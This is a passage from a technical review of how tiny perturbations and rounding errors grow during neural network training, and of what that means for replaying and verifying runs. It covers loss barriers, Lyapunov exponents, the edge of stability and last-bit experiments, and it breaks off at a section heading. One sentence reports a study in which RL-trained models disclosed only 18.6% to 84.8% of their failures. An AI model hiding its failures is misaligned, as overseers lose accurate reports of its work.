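In these experiments the copies received different batches at every step after the split, so the results can't show whether a single change would have been enough, or how large it would have to be. In the "Butterfly Effect" experiments, Kwok and colleagues instead perturbed one of two copies once, at step t, then trained both identically to the end and compared them. Without a perturbation, the two copies stayed identical. They used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation follows the gradient of a freshly drawn batch, so it resembles one extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation consists of random numbers, scaled in each layer like the network's initial weights. Kwok and colleagues set the size of each perturbation as a fraction of the size of the initial weights.

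Their main test network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A batch perturbation of 0.01% before the first step led to a large barrier by the end of training. They then applied the perturbation to fewer and fewer weights, and changing just one weight still produced a barrier, even though the total change was well below the usual hardware noise.

This sensitivity fell quickly. The same small perturbations led to much lower barriers when the team applied them 0.5% of the way through training (about 125 steps), while the learning rate was still rising towards its maximum at 2%. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier. The network therefore kept getting more stable long after Frankle and colleagues' copies became connected, although a large enough change could still push it into another basin. *From the Loss Landscape to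 Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that increasingly large random perturbations during training brought back barriers between copies that would otherwise have been connected.

At the start of training, the direction of the perturbation had little effect on whether a barrier appeared. Later, the network withstood Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. Rounding errors need not resemble either kind, so the late results are a less certain guide to the effects of numerical noise than the early ones.

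Kwok and colleagues also compared their method with the earlier one. In one set of runs, the copies differed only in the batch noise of a single training step and then trained identically. In the other, the copies received different batch noise from that step onward. As expected, the single disturbance gave lower barriers, so experiments that use it provide a lower limit on the barriers that ordinary training noise would cause.

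### Realigned neurons and the pattern of growth

The barriers might have appeared only because the perturbed network had learned the same function with its neurons in another order, as in the absolute-value example. Kwok and colleagues checked this with an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights closer to the other's, but this did not lower the barriers. The algorithm doesn't always find the best order, so a different reordering could still lower them. However, in earlier research the same method partly lowered barriers even between networks with different random starting weights, which makes it less likely that the algorithm missed a good match here.

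A second measurement supports the conclusion that the networks had learned different things. The team compared the outputs of the last block of layers across 1,000 pictures, using a score that ignores the order of the neurons. Earlier and larger perturbations produced bigger differences, and pairs with higher barriers also differed more. Averaging the predictions of the original and perturbed networks improved accuracy more when the score showed a larger difference. Even pairs with no barrier differed somewhat.

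Kwok and colleagues found that neither the weight distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of a run, and that the curves for perturbations of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. If training multiplied every small difference by the same factor at each step, the weight distance would grow exponentially and stay proportional to the original perturbation. The curves are still compatible with a short exponential phase, because a difference that soon reached a limit would then depend little on its original size.

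### Training settings that change the sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with other settings. Extending the warm-up (the opening period in which the learning rate rises) from 2% to 20% of training lowered the barriers. A network with fewer but wider layers and a similar number of weights was the most stable. Combining it with the longer warm-up improved stability further, but a perturbation at initialization still led to a barrier. Switching from SGD to Adam made training more sensitive to perturbations.

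The results for batch size and weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step) are unclear because the paper is inconsistent. According to its main text and Kwok and colleagues' poster, larger batches made training more stable and weight decay made it less stable, but both effects are reversed in an appendix. The runs also differed in length, with 25,000 steps in the standard setting, 20,000 with weight decay and 10,000 with the larger batch. Until someone repeats these comparisons, neither setting is a dependable way to make runs easier to replay.

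Summers and Dinneen's results give some support to the finding about wide networks. They trained versions of their ResNet-14 from one eighth to eight times the normal width, and churn from a one-bit change fell from 38.0% in the narrowest network to 3.8% in the widest. However, churn from all sources of randomness together fell almost identically, from 40.8% to 3.8%. Wider networks gave more consistent answers overall, possibly because they were also more accurate, but changing one bit still had about as much effect as all sources of randomness combined.

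### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts after the sensitive opening period, and pretrained image networks were more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, or the reverse. When fine-tuning started from fully pretrained weights, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial scale produced barriers of at most 0.01. Networks with less pretraining were less stable, and training a ResNet-50 from random weights produced even larger barriers.

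The same runs look much less stable when measured by the distance between their weights. In the CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 direction, the team perturbed the weights at the start of fine-tuning by between 0.001% and 1%. The smallest perturbation left the finished networks 39.4 apart, and the largest, a thousand times bigger, left them 40.4 apart. Both had a barrier of zero to two decimal places. Delaying the perturbation until a tenth of the way through fine-tuning lowered the distance only to about 38. Judged by the loss barrier, these runs were almost perfectly stable, but someone comparing their weights would have found a substantial difference after even the smallest perturbation.

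In BERT and OLMo, more pretraining sometimes reduced stability. Of the three BERT checkpoints, the longest-trained was the least stable on two tasks: QNLI, where the model judges whether a text answers a question, and RTE, where it judges whether one text follows from another. The OLMo checkpoints had been pretrained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and the later ones tended to have higher barriers. An image transformer that had received an extra round of training on ImageNet also had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without that round.

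Kwok and colleagues suggest that the heavily trained models were brittle because they had overfitted their pretraining data, but the evidence for this is weak. They point out that the longest-trained BERT scored worse on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning, but at that stage all three checkpoints were close to the 50% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning, the longest-trained one had the highest accuracy on both tasks. The language-model results average only two runs per setting, so they establish that extra pretraining can reduce stability but give little evidence of how often it does.

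The relation between weight distance and loss barriers also varied between models. In the small image networks, the barrier rose roughly exponentially with the distance. In BERT and the image transformers, the relation was weak or absent. The fine-tuned OLMo models looked more like the small image networks than like BERT.

### Noise that begins after 50 epochs

Summers and Dinneen tested whether the start of training explains why so many sources of randomness have the same effect. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-14 identically for a chosen number of epochs, then gave each copy a different seed for one source of randomness and measured the spread of accuracy at the end of training. The spread was nearly as large after a delay of 50 of the 500 epochs as with no delay, and it shrank gradually with longer delays. If only the start mattered, the spread should have fallen sharply after a delay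 of a few epochs, so they concluded that the beginning of training was not particularly sensitive.

Fifty epochs are about 4,900 steps, or 10% of the run. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, copies of ResNet-20, a similar network, were already connected if they split after 3% of training. The results seem incompatible, but this may be because the experiments differ in two ways. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once and measured barriers, while Summers and Dinneen kept adding new differences until the end of training and measured how much accuracy varied.

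The older experiments help to separate these explanations. Frankle and colleagues gave their copies different noise until the end of training, as Summers and Dinneen did, and the barriers still disappeared after an early split. Continuing noise therefore can't account for the whole conflict. An appendix to the paper by Frankle and colleagues shows why the choice of measure matters so much. For the full networks, the number of pictures that the two copies classified differently stayed about the same wherever they split the run, and they found no relation between this number and the barrier. The copies also ended far apart in weights. For the ResNet-20 split after 2,000 steps, the distance between them was more than half the distance between the network's weights at the start and end of training.

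Two networks can therefore lie in the same basin and disagree on about as many pictures as networks in different basins, but this isn't true of every network. After Frankle and colleagues removed most of the weights from a ResNet-20, the copies disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test pictures when the split came at the start, but on only about 350 once the barrier had gone. Fort and colleagues found that even full networks disagreed less the later the split came, though the late copies still gave noticeably different answers. They divided the disagreement by the amount expected from two networks with unrelated errors, and in their main test they kept the learning rate constant. Either choice might explain why their results differ from Frankle and colleagues' counts.

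Accuracy spread is also a poor measure for detecting a moderate fall in disagreement, because it changes with the square root of the disagreement rate. If delaying the noise by 50 epochs lowered disagreement by a fifth, a spread of 0.25 points would drop only to about 0.22. Summers and Dinneen estimated the spread from 100 runs, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.02 points, so they could easily have missed such a change.

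The square-root relation assumes independent errors, which is reasonable for a 500-epoch run but not for a very short one. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found that the measured accuracy spread closely matched the spread expected from independent errors after 64 epochs. After four epochs, the measured spread was 0.56 points and the expected spread was 0.22, because some networks really were better than others. A steady accuracy spread in a 500-epoch run therefore mostly shows that the copies still get different borderline pictures wrong, and does not show that they end in different basins.

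This resolves most of the conflict. Early training largely determines which basin an image network ends in, while later noise can still change the weights and many individual answers within that basin. These image experiments provide little evidence about how many pictures the finished networks disagree on after a single tiny change late in training.

### Later changes in language models

In two experiments from 2026, researchers made single changes during the pretraining of small language models. For *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, from eight seeds. In some runs, they replaced one of the 256 pieces of text in a batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak. These runs were bit-identical to their unchanged twins until then, and both used the same batches and deterministic arithmetic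 afterwards. The replacement changed the batch's gradient by a little over 2% of its size.

By the end of training, the weights of a changed run and its twin were 235 apart, or 44% of the average distance between models with different seeds. The barrier between them was 0.148, or 3% of the barrier between models with different seeds. The distance was almost the same whether the inserted passage was fluent prose or random characters. A change 2% of the way through training thus moved the language model's weights a long way but left it in roughly the same basin, much as in the image experiments.

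Neither percentage is exact. Different seeds give networks a different internal arrangement, which inflates the distance between them, so 44% is probably too low. The barrier between seeds was so high that it may have been close to its maximum, which makes the 3% harder to interpret. The 44% is also hard to compare with the reruns by Chang and colleagues, which ended at 93% to 94% of the distance between seeds. In those runs, rounding differed from the first step to the last. Either the earlier start or the continuing noise could explain the larger figure, but the models and the length of training also differed.

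The second experiment showed a sensitive period well after the start of training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At each of ten checkpoints, they copied the model, perturbed some copies by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and continued training all the copies on the same batches. When they perturbed the weights at step 2,000, the next update 200 steps later differed between the copies by 96% of its own size. When they perturbed them at step 4,000, the difference was 3.9%.

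The contrast persisted with longer training. After 1,000 further steps, copies split at step 2,000 disagreed on the most likely next token about 27% of the time, compared with 1% to 1.5% for copies split at step 4,000. Average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 in either case. Liu and colleagues explain this by the many positions where the model gives its top two tokens nearly equal probability, so a tiny change can reverse which is more likely while barely changing the loss.

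Perturbing Adam's running averages had about as much effect as perturbing the weights, so a small error in the saved optimizer state could matter as much as one in the saved weights.

These results are compatible with the very early peak that Kwok and colleagues found. The first 0.5% of a 5,000-step run is only 25 steps, and ten checkpoints are too few to show such a short period. Liu and colleagues also followed the copies for at most 2,000 steps and compared weights, updates and predictions, which can change considerably without creating a barrier. Their results do rule out, at least for this small model, a steady decline in every kind of sensitivity after the opening steps.

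The effect may be weaker in larger models. When Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo 2 1B from a published checkpoint, their perturbations changed about 2.3% of the most likely next tokens on average, both after 200 steps and after 1,000. That result comes from one run, and the model's earlier training, rather than its size, could explain it.

The timing also varied across three seeds in the small model. The most sensitive checkpoint found was at step 2,000 in the first run, 1,500 in the second and 3,500 in the third, and the response to a perturbation was about four times weaker in the third run than in the other two. Saving more checkpoints early in training could miss a later sensitive period, and a verifier could not predict from the training recipe alone when that period would come.

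## How a small difference grows from step to step

In the experiments described so far, the same small change shrank at some points in training and grew at others. Much of this is explained by a short formula that relates the difference between two runs after a training step to the difference before it, the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. The formula holds only while the difference is small, as it usually is when a replay begins.

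### The difference after one step

Suppose two runs receive the same batches, and at step t their weights are Wₜ and Wₜ + dₜ. Under plain gradient descent, each run subtracts η times its own gradient. Subtracting one update from the other gives

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − η [∇Lₜ(Wₜ + dₜ) − ∇Lₜ(Wₜ)] + eₜ

where Lₜ is the loss on that step's batch, ∇ stands for the gradient, η is the learning rate, and eₜ is the difference between the rounding errors that the two runs make during the step.

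When dₜ is small, the bracket is very nearly Hₜdₜ. Hₜ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes. The formula becomes

dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) dₜ + eₜ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The new difference is therefore the old difference, minus a term that arises because the two runs now have different gradients, plus fresh rounding noise. A replay from an exact checkpoint starts with d = 0, so its whole reproduction error comes from the e terms and from what later steps do to them.

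With momentum, d must also include the difference between the two runs' momentum sums. If δW is the difference in weights and δv the difference in momentum, then, leaving out rounding,

δWₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) δWₜ − ημ δvₜ

δvₜ₊₁ = Hₜ δWₜ + μ δvₜ

This is still one matrix acting on one combined difference.

### Valleys and hilltops

For a model with a single weight, H is just a number h, the curvature, and each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no fresh rounding, a difference of 10⁻⁸ develops as follows:

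| Curvature h | Factor per step | Size of the difference after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 18 | −0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 20 | −1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 22 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| −1 | 1.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Positive curvature means the loss forms a valley. Both runs move towards the bottom, and the one further away takes the larger step, so they usually draw together. At a curvature of 18, each run overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it than before, so the difference changes sign but still shrinks. When the curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 here, each run lands further from the bottom than it started, and the difference grows. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) derives the same limit for a single run's distance from the bottom.

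Where the curvature h is negative, the loss curves downwards, as on a hilltop. Two runs on opposite sides of the top move apart, and two on the same side separate because the one further down is on steeper ground. The factor 1 − ηh is then greater than 1 for every positive learning rate η.

Lowering the learning rate affects the two kinds of growth differently. At a curvature of 22, halving the rate to 0.05 changes the factor from −1.2 to −0.1, so the difference shrinks instead of growing. At a curvature of −1, the same change only lowers the factor from 1.1 to 1.05. Training then needs about twice as many steps to make the same progress, and 200 steps at 1.05 enlarge a difference slightly more than 100 steps at 1.1.

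### Many weights at once

In a network with many weights, the curvature of the loss varies by direction. The Hessian multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a single number, the eigenvalue, which is the curvature in that direction. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the one-weight formula applies separately along each eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore shows whether the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η, but not whether any direction has negative curvature.

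In large networks, many directions are flat, meaning that training neither shrinks nor enlarges a small difference along them. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that fits its training data perfectly and has D weights, q outputs and N training examples. If D is larger than qN, at least D − qN directions have a factor of exactly 1. For a network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, that is at least half of all directions.

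Belrose and Scherlis (2024) found a similar pattern over a whole training run. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, they trained a network with 4,810 weights on small images of digits for 25 epochs and calculated how the final weights respond to small changes in the initial ones. Training magnified changes in about 500 directions, in some by orders of magnitude. It shrank changes in about 750 directions and left them almost unchanged in about 3,000. Changes in this last group had practically no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images.

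If a rounding error pointed in a random direction, about a tenth of its squared length would lie in those 500 directions, so some of it would grow. Belrose and Scherlis attribute the growth to negative curvature, because training on a convex loss cannot magnify a difference if the learning rate is below the stability limit. The argument depends on that condition because a learning rate above the limit makes training overshoot, which enlarges differences even on a convex loss.

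### The Lyapunov exponent

Over several steps, the matrices multiply. If Jₜ = I − ηHₜ and rounding adds nothing new, the difference after k steps is

dₜ₊ₖ = Jₜ₊ₖ₋₁ … Jₜ₊₁ Jₜ dₜ

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average growth of the logarithm of the difference per step:

λₖ = (1/k) ln( ‖dₜ₊ₖ‖ / ‖dₜ‖ )

A difference that grows from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ in 500 steps has an exponent of ln(1,000)/500, or about 0.014, which means it grows by about 1.4% per step. The exponent depends on the direction of the initial difference. Its largest possible value over k steps is (1/k) ln ‖Jₜ₊ₖ₋₁ … Jₜ‖, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

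The exponent averages logarithms because growth factors multiply. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, and the curvature h is 5 for half the batches and −6 for the other half. The growth factors |1 − ηh| are then 0.5 and 1.6. They average 1.05, but one batch of each kind multiplies the difference by 0.8. The exponent is ½ ln 0.8, or −0.11, so differences typically shrink even though the average curvature is negative. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves in general for one dimension that the average of ln |1 − ηh| over the batches determines whether differences typically shrink. Sufficiently varied batches can therefore hold a run at a point that full-batch gradient descent would leave.

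With many weights, the directions of growth also matter. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compared the sharpest direction of the loss at consecutive steps and found angles of 74 to 88 degrees between them. Several directions had almost the same curvature, and which of them was sharpest kept changing. A difference along the sharpest direction at one step may therefore be almost at right angles to the sharpest direction at the next, so multiplying the largest growth factors from each step would overestimate the growth. To measure several exponents at once, the paper follows six small differences and makes them perpendicular again after every step. Otherwise, they would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction.

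The limiting Lyapunov exponent is the value that λₖ approaches as k goes to infinity. Chemnitz and colleagues apply the Furstenberg–Kesten theorem to training to show that this limit exists for a random sequence of batches at a fixed set of weights that fits all the data. Runs that start close enough to those weights can converge to them if the limit is negative, but not if it is positive.

A real training run meets none of these conditions, because its weights move, its learning rate usually changes, and it ends. A verifier also needs to know how much errors grow during a replay, which the limit doesn't show. If differences grow for 1,000 steps and then shrink slowly forever, the limiting exponent is negative, but a replay of those 1,000 steps would still enlarge every error. The finite-time exponent for the replayed segment measures that growth directly.

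### Rounding noise at every step

In a direction with a constant factor a, a replay that starts from an exact checkpoint has a difference after k steps of

dₖ = eₖ₋₁ + a eₖ₋₂ + a² eₖ₋₃ + … + aᵏ⁻¹ e₀

What this sum comes to depends on a and on whether the errors tend to cancel.

When |a| is below 1 (**contraction**), old errors fade, so the total stays bounded. If no single error is larger than ε, the total is below ε/(1 − |a|). If the errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the total approaches σ/√(1 − a²).

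**The neutral case (a = 1).** Every error keeps its original size. The variances of independent errors add, so the total grows like σ√k. Errors with a constant bias ε add up to kε.

**Expansion (|a| above 1).** The oldest errors contribute the most because they have had the most steps to grow. For a above 1, a constant error ε at each step adds up to ε(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1) after k steps. The typical total from independent errors also grows in proportion to aᵏ once k is large.

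The table shows the total as a multiple of one step's error:

| Factor | Errors | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | independent | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | constant | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | independent | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 1 | constant | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.01 | independent | 18 | 150,000 | about 10⁴⁴ |
| 1.01 | constant | 170 | 2.1 million | about 10⁴⁵ |

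After 100 steps, the three factors give totals within a factor of three of each other, so a short replay may not show which kind of growth is under way. After 1,000 steps, the totals clearly differ. Rounding a float32 weight of 0.01 causes an error of up to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If an error of that size recurred with the same sign at every step, a factor of 1.01 would bring the total error to a tenth of the weight within 1,000 steps. The expansion value in the last column has no physical meaning, because the formula fails long before a difference gets that large.

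An error can stay bounded and still become large. Adam's running average of squared gradients multiplies its old value by β₂ at each step, so an existing error shrinks by the same factor. If the same rounding error ε is added at every step, the total builds up to ε/(1 − β₂), which is 1,000 times ε at the common setting β₂ = 0.999. Independent errors build up to only about 22 times their size. *BReD* (2026) compared this formula with the errors in running averages stored with very few bits. Rounding to the nearest value led to large accumulated errors, but rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero, kept them bounded.

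Rounding to the nearest value can be biased for many steps in a row. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied systems that keep float32 weights for training and a bfloat16 copy for generating text. The copy lagged behind by 50 to 150 steps, and its rounding errors kept the same sign throughout the lag. Over k such steps, these errors would add up in proportion to k, whereas errors from random rounding are independent from step to step and add up like √k. These errors differ from those caused by changing the order of addition, but they show why a verifier cannot assume that errors are independent.

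### The edge of stability

Overshooting doesn't enlarge a difference when sharpness is well below 2/η. But Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all the training data, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η. They call this rise progressive sharpening. Sharpness then hovers at or just above 2/η while the loss continues to fall unevenly, a regime they call the edge of stability.

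One experiment used a network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the sharpness threshold at 200. Once sharpness crossed the threshold, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the one-weight formula predicts. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. With a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing without limit, but in the real network the loss soon began to fall again.

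*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes how variation in curvature limits the swings when the loss is not quadratic. When the weights swing widely, the average gradient over the two sides of the valley includes a push towards flatter ground, and this push grows with the square of the swing's size. The push lowers sharpness below the threshold, the swings shrink, and sharpness begins to rise again. The weights change sides at every step, the size of the swings changes more slowly, and their center drifts most slowly.

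The same matrix determines how a single run oscillates and how the difference between two runs changes. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) obtains the 2/η limit by subtracting one step's update equation from the next, in effect treating a run and the same run one step later as two trajectories. Along the sharpest direction, the factor is −1.02 when sharpness is 1% above the limit and −0.98 when it is 1% below. The edge of stability therefore allows bursts of growth and prevents strong damping in the sharpest directions, but it does not by itself imply sustained exponential growth, because the factor keeps returning to about −1. At exactly −1, a constant error cancels every two steps, but independent errors still accumulate like √k.

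Other optimizers have different thresholds. With momentum, the limit is (2 + 2μ)/η, or 3.8/η when μ is 0.9. Adam rescales each weight's update, so the relevant quantity is the sharpness after the same rescaling, known as preconditioned sharpness. For AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, Regis and Chewi derive the limit

(1 − ηζ/2) × 2(1 + β₁) / (η(1 − β₁))

where ζ sets the strength of the decay. With β₁ = 0.9 and a small ηζ, this is about 38/η.

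How sharpness behaves is less clear in the kind of training that verifiers would check. Cohen and colleagues note that with small random batches, sharpness does not level off at any fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size strongly influence it. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness increases only when the level at which it would settle is above its starting level and the learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

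*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that language models trained at a constant learning rate show both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability in preconditioned sharpness. It also notes that most earlier studies stopped at about 10 million parameters because computing sharpness takes a lot of computation. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) finds negative curvature in several large-scale training setups with AdamW, and treats it as a separate reason the usual stability analysis fails. Both kinds of growth in the one-weight formula are therefore possible in language models, and measuring sharpness alone would reveal only one of them.

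### Last-bit errors in every update

In *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022) connected this theory to rounding by injecting the smallest possible errors throughout training. The normal update subtracts η × g from the weights, where g is the gradient or momentum. The researchers instead subtracted (η/k) × (k × g), with k an odd number such as 3. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic, but the extra multiplication and division can change the last bit of the result. Each choice of k gives a different pattern of changes.

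Everything else was fixed, including the starting weights, the batches and the order of GPU operations. Powers of two served as a check because they change only the exponent of a binary number and so cause no rounding. Training with k = 2, 4 or 8 gave the same accuracy as the normal update, and k = 6 or 12 gave the same accuracy as k = 3.

The main test used ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.1. Sun and colleagues combined six values of k, including the normal update, with six batch orders. The average standard deviation in test accuracy was 0.16 percentage points when only k changed and 0.17 when only the batch order changed, even though changing the batches disturbed each gradient about 200 million times as much as the last-bit errors did.

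They first suspected ReLU, the function that many networks apply to each neuron's output. It passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0, so its slope jumps at zero. They replaced it with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape, and also tried another network, VGG-16, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures:

| Network and data | Accuracy spread, last-bit errors | Accuracy spread, batch order |
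|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 with ReLU, CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-56 with Swish, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-56 with Swish, Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| VGG-16 with Swish, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| VGG-16 with Swish, Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With Adam in place of SGD, both sources again gave similar spreads, of roughly 0.2 points.

The table does not show that rounding matters more than batch order. The 0.09 in the second row comes from the normal update alone, and the average over all six values of k is 0.13. Each standard deviation also comes from only six runs. Accuracy spread is a weak measure of how much two models differ, as the one-bit experiments showed, and Sun and colleagues did not report prediction churn. Their results agree with those of Summers and Dinneen, but they are better evidence that last-bit errors grow than of how much the finished models differ.

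They also compared the weights of two runs. For each weight, they divided the difference by the average size of the two values, then averaged the results over the network. This measure rose quickly early in training and leveled off later, when the learning rate was lower.

A further test varied the learning rate over the opening stretch of training. Runs with lower rates took more steps, so that the rate multiplied by the number of steps stayed constant. The difference between the runs grew when the rate was above a certain threshold and shrank when it was below. It shrank, for example, at a rate of 3.125 × 10⁻⁶, which is 32,000 times lower than the normal 0.1. The network still learned at that rate, but far too slowly for this to be a practical way to keep the runs from diverging.

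Under the one-weight formula, this suggests that overshooting was the main cause of growth in that stretch, since a lower learning rate would not have removed growth from negative curvature. A lower rate also makes the injected errors smaller, because the last bit of a smaller update represents a smaller amount, so a small final difference would be weak evidence for overshooting. The difference shrank as training went on, which is stronger evidence.

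### Instability in certain steps and weights

Training can work even if the growth comes from instability. Sun and colleagues call the instability "restrained", meaning that it affects only some of the weights for some of the time and limits itself before it can ruin the run.

They worked this out for a network with one layer of image filters, trained on a single picture. Near the point where the Swish function switches between off and on, they approximated the training rule by a linear one and split the filter into spatial frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine ones. Each frequency ω then has its own factor per step:

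A(ω) = 1 − η (α + ½ aβ |Î(ω)|²)

Here α is the strength of weight decay, a is the network's output minus the correct answer, β sets how abruptly Swish switches, and |Î(ω)| is the strength of that frequency in the picture. The formula is the same as the one-weight formula, with the bracket as the curvature. If the output is too low, a is negative, so the curvature can be negative too unless weight decay is strong enough. If the curvature is larger than 2/η, the filter overshoots.

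Either kind of instability pushes the filter away from the switching point. Once the function is clearly on or clearly off, a different, often stable, linear rule applies. The training data can then push the filter back towards the switching point, where the growth resumes. Small errors grow during each unstable period, although the filter as a whole stays bounded.

In a test of this network, learning rates below 0.03 gave smooth training and did not amplify last-bit errors. Between 0.03 and 0.1, the loss oscillated, and the errors grew rapidly before leveling off. Above 0.1, the loss blew up. Sharpness stayed below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, at the low rates and repeatedly crossed it at the intermediate ones, which links the instability to the edge of stability. Deeper networks became unstable at lower learning rates. In one comparison, the highest stable learning rate was between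 90 and 100 for one layer, but only between 10 and 20 for two.

The theory explains the mechanism better than it predicts numbers. For filters of limited size, the calculated minimum for weight decay was about 30 to 280 times higher than the measured one. The link from this small network to ResNet-56 is also indirect, because Sun and colleagues reported sharpness only for much smaller networks. It rests on the learning-rate test and an approximate argument that each layer behaves like a one-layer network.

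### Where the linear formula fails

The formula assumes that a tiny change in the weights causes a proportionally tiny change in the update. ReLU breaks this assumption whenever a neuron's input is positive in one run and negative in the other. For that training example, the gradient passes through the neuron in one run and not in the other, however small the difference in weights was. If that difference were ten times smaller, about a tenth as many neurons would be affected, but the effect of each would be as large as before. The Swish results show that the difference between runs grows even without such jumps, though they may add to the growth.

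Low-precision numbers create similar jumps. Many training programs keep float32 weights but calculate with a bfloat16 copy. Gao and Gao show that rounding to this copy discards any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, unless the change carries the weight past the midpoint between two bfloat16 values. In a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copied weights changed at each step.

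The same threshold applies to the difference between two runs. Suppose every float32 weight differs between the runs by one unit in its last bit. The gap between adjacent bfloat16 values is 65,536 times as wide as that difference, so if the weights are spread evenly within the gaps, about one in 65,536 of the bfloat16 copies will differ, each by a full gap. For a model with a billion weights, that is about 15,000 weights. The L2 distance between the two sets of copies is then 256 times the distance between the float32 weights, even though nearly all the copies match.

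Adam can enlarge a rounding error by dividing by a small number. At the first step, its two corrected averages are the gradient and its square, so the update is η g/(|g| + ε), where ε is usually 10⁻⁸. Suppose a weight's true gradient is close to zero, and rounding makes it 10⁻⁷ in one run and −10⁻⁷ in the other. With a learning rate η of 0.001, plain gradient descent would move the two copies of the weight 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, but Adam moves them 0.0018 apart. At later steps, the averages smooth out such sign changes, but weights with consistently small gradients remain sensitive. The AdamW threshold doesn't account for this effect because its derivation treats the divisor as fixed. The effect may help explain why Kwok and colleagues found Adam more sensitive to perturbations than SGD.

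In reinforcement learning, a small difference can also grow suddenly because the model generates its own training text. If a rounding difference changes one word, the runs no longer train on the same data. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) kept the seed and the overall batch size fixed and changed only how the program divided each batch into smaller parts. Across six ways of dividing the batches, the trained models disclosed between 18.6% and 84.8% of their failures, while the share of problems they solved varied much less, from 32.7% to 46.3%.

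Finally, exponential growth cannot continue once the difference is large, because the Hessian at one model's weights then gives little information about the gradient at the other's. Belrose and Scherlis found that, in their small network, the linear prediction failed for initial changes between 0.1 and 1 in the fastest-growing direction, but held even for a change of 1,000 in a typical unaffected direction. Two models with weights of similar size also cannot get arbitrarily far apart. Even Chang and colleagues' models with different seeds ended up separated by only about √2 times the size of their weights.

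At 1.4% growth per step, a perturbation 1,000 times larger reaches this ceiling only about 500 steps sooner. That difference could easily go unnoticed in a run of 25,000 steps, which fits Kwok and colleagues' nearly identical curves.

Weights can therefore stay within bounds even when the Lyapunov exponent is positive. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, give an example where the loss is a smooth curve with fine ripples. When the learning rate is too large for gradient descent to follow the ripples but small enough for it to follow the overall curve, gradient descent becomes chaotic even though it has no random input. Runs from nearby starting points separate exponentially, but they all stay in the same region and, over time, spend similar proportions of their steps in each part of it.

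## Measured growth rates and whether training is chaotic

In three papers from 2024 to 2026, physicists at an institute in Palma de Mallorca measured how fast tiny differences grow while small neural networks train. At learning rates that suited these networks, the differences grew exponentially at first, and the physicists describe this stage of training as chaotic. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in a larger image network and did not find it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the physicists measured the first few dozen steps, while Kwok and colleagues looked at whole runs.

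### What chaos requires besides a positive exponent

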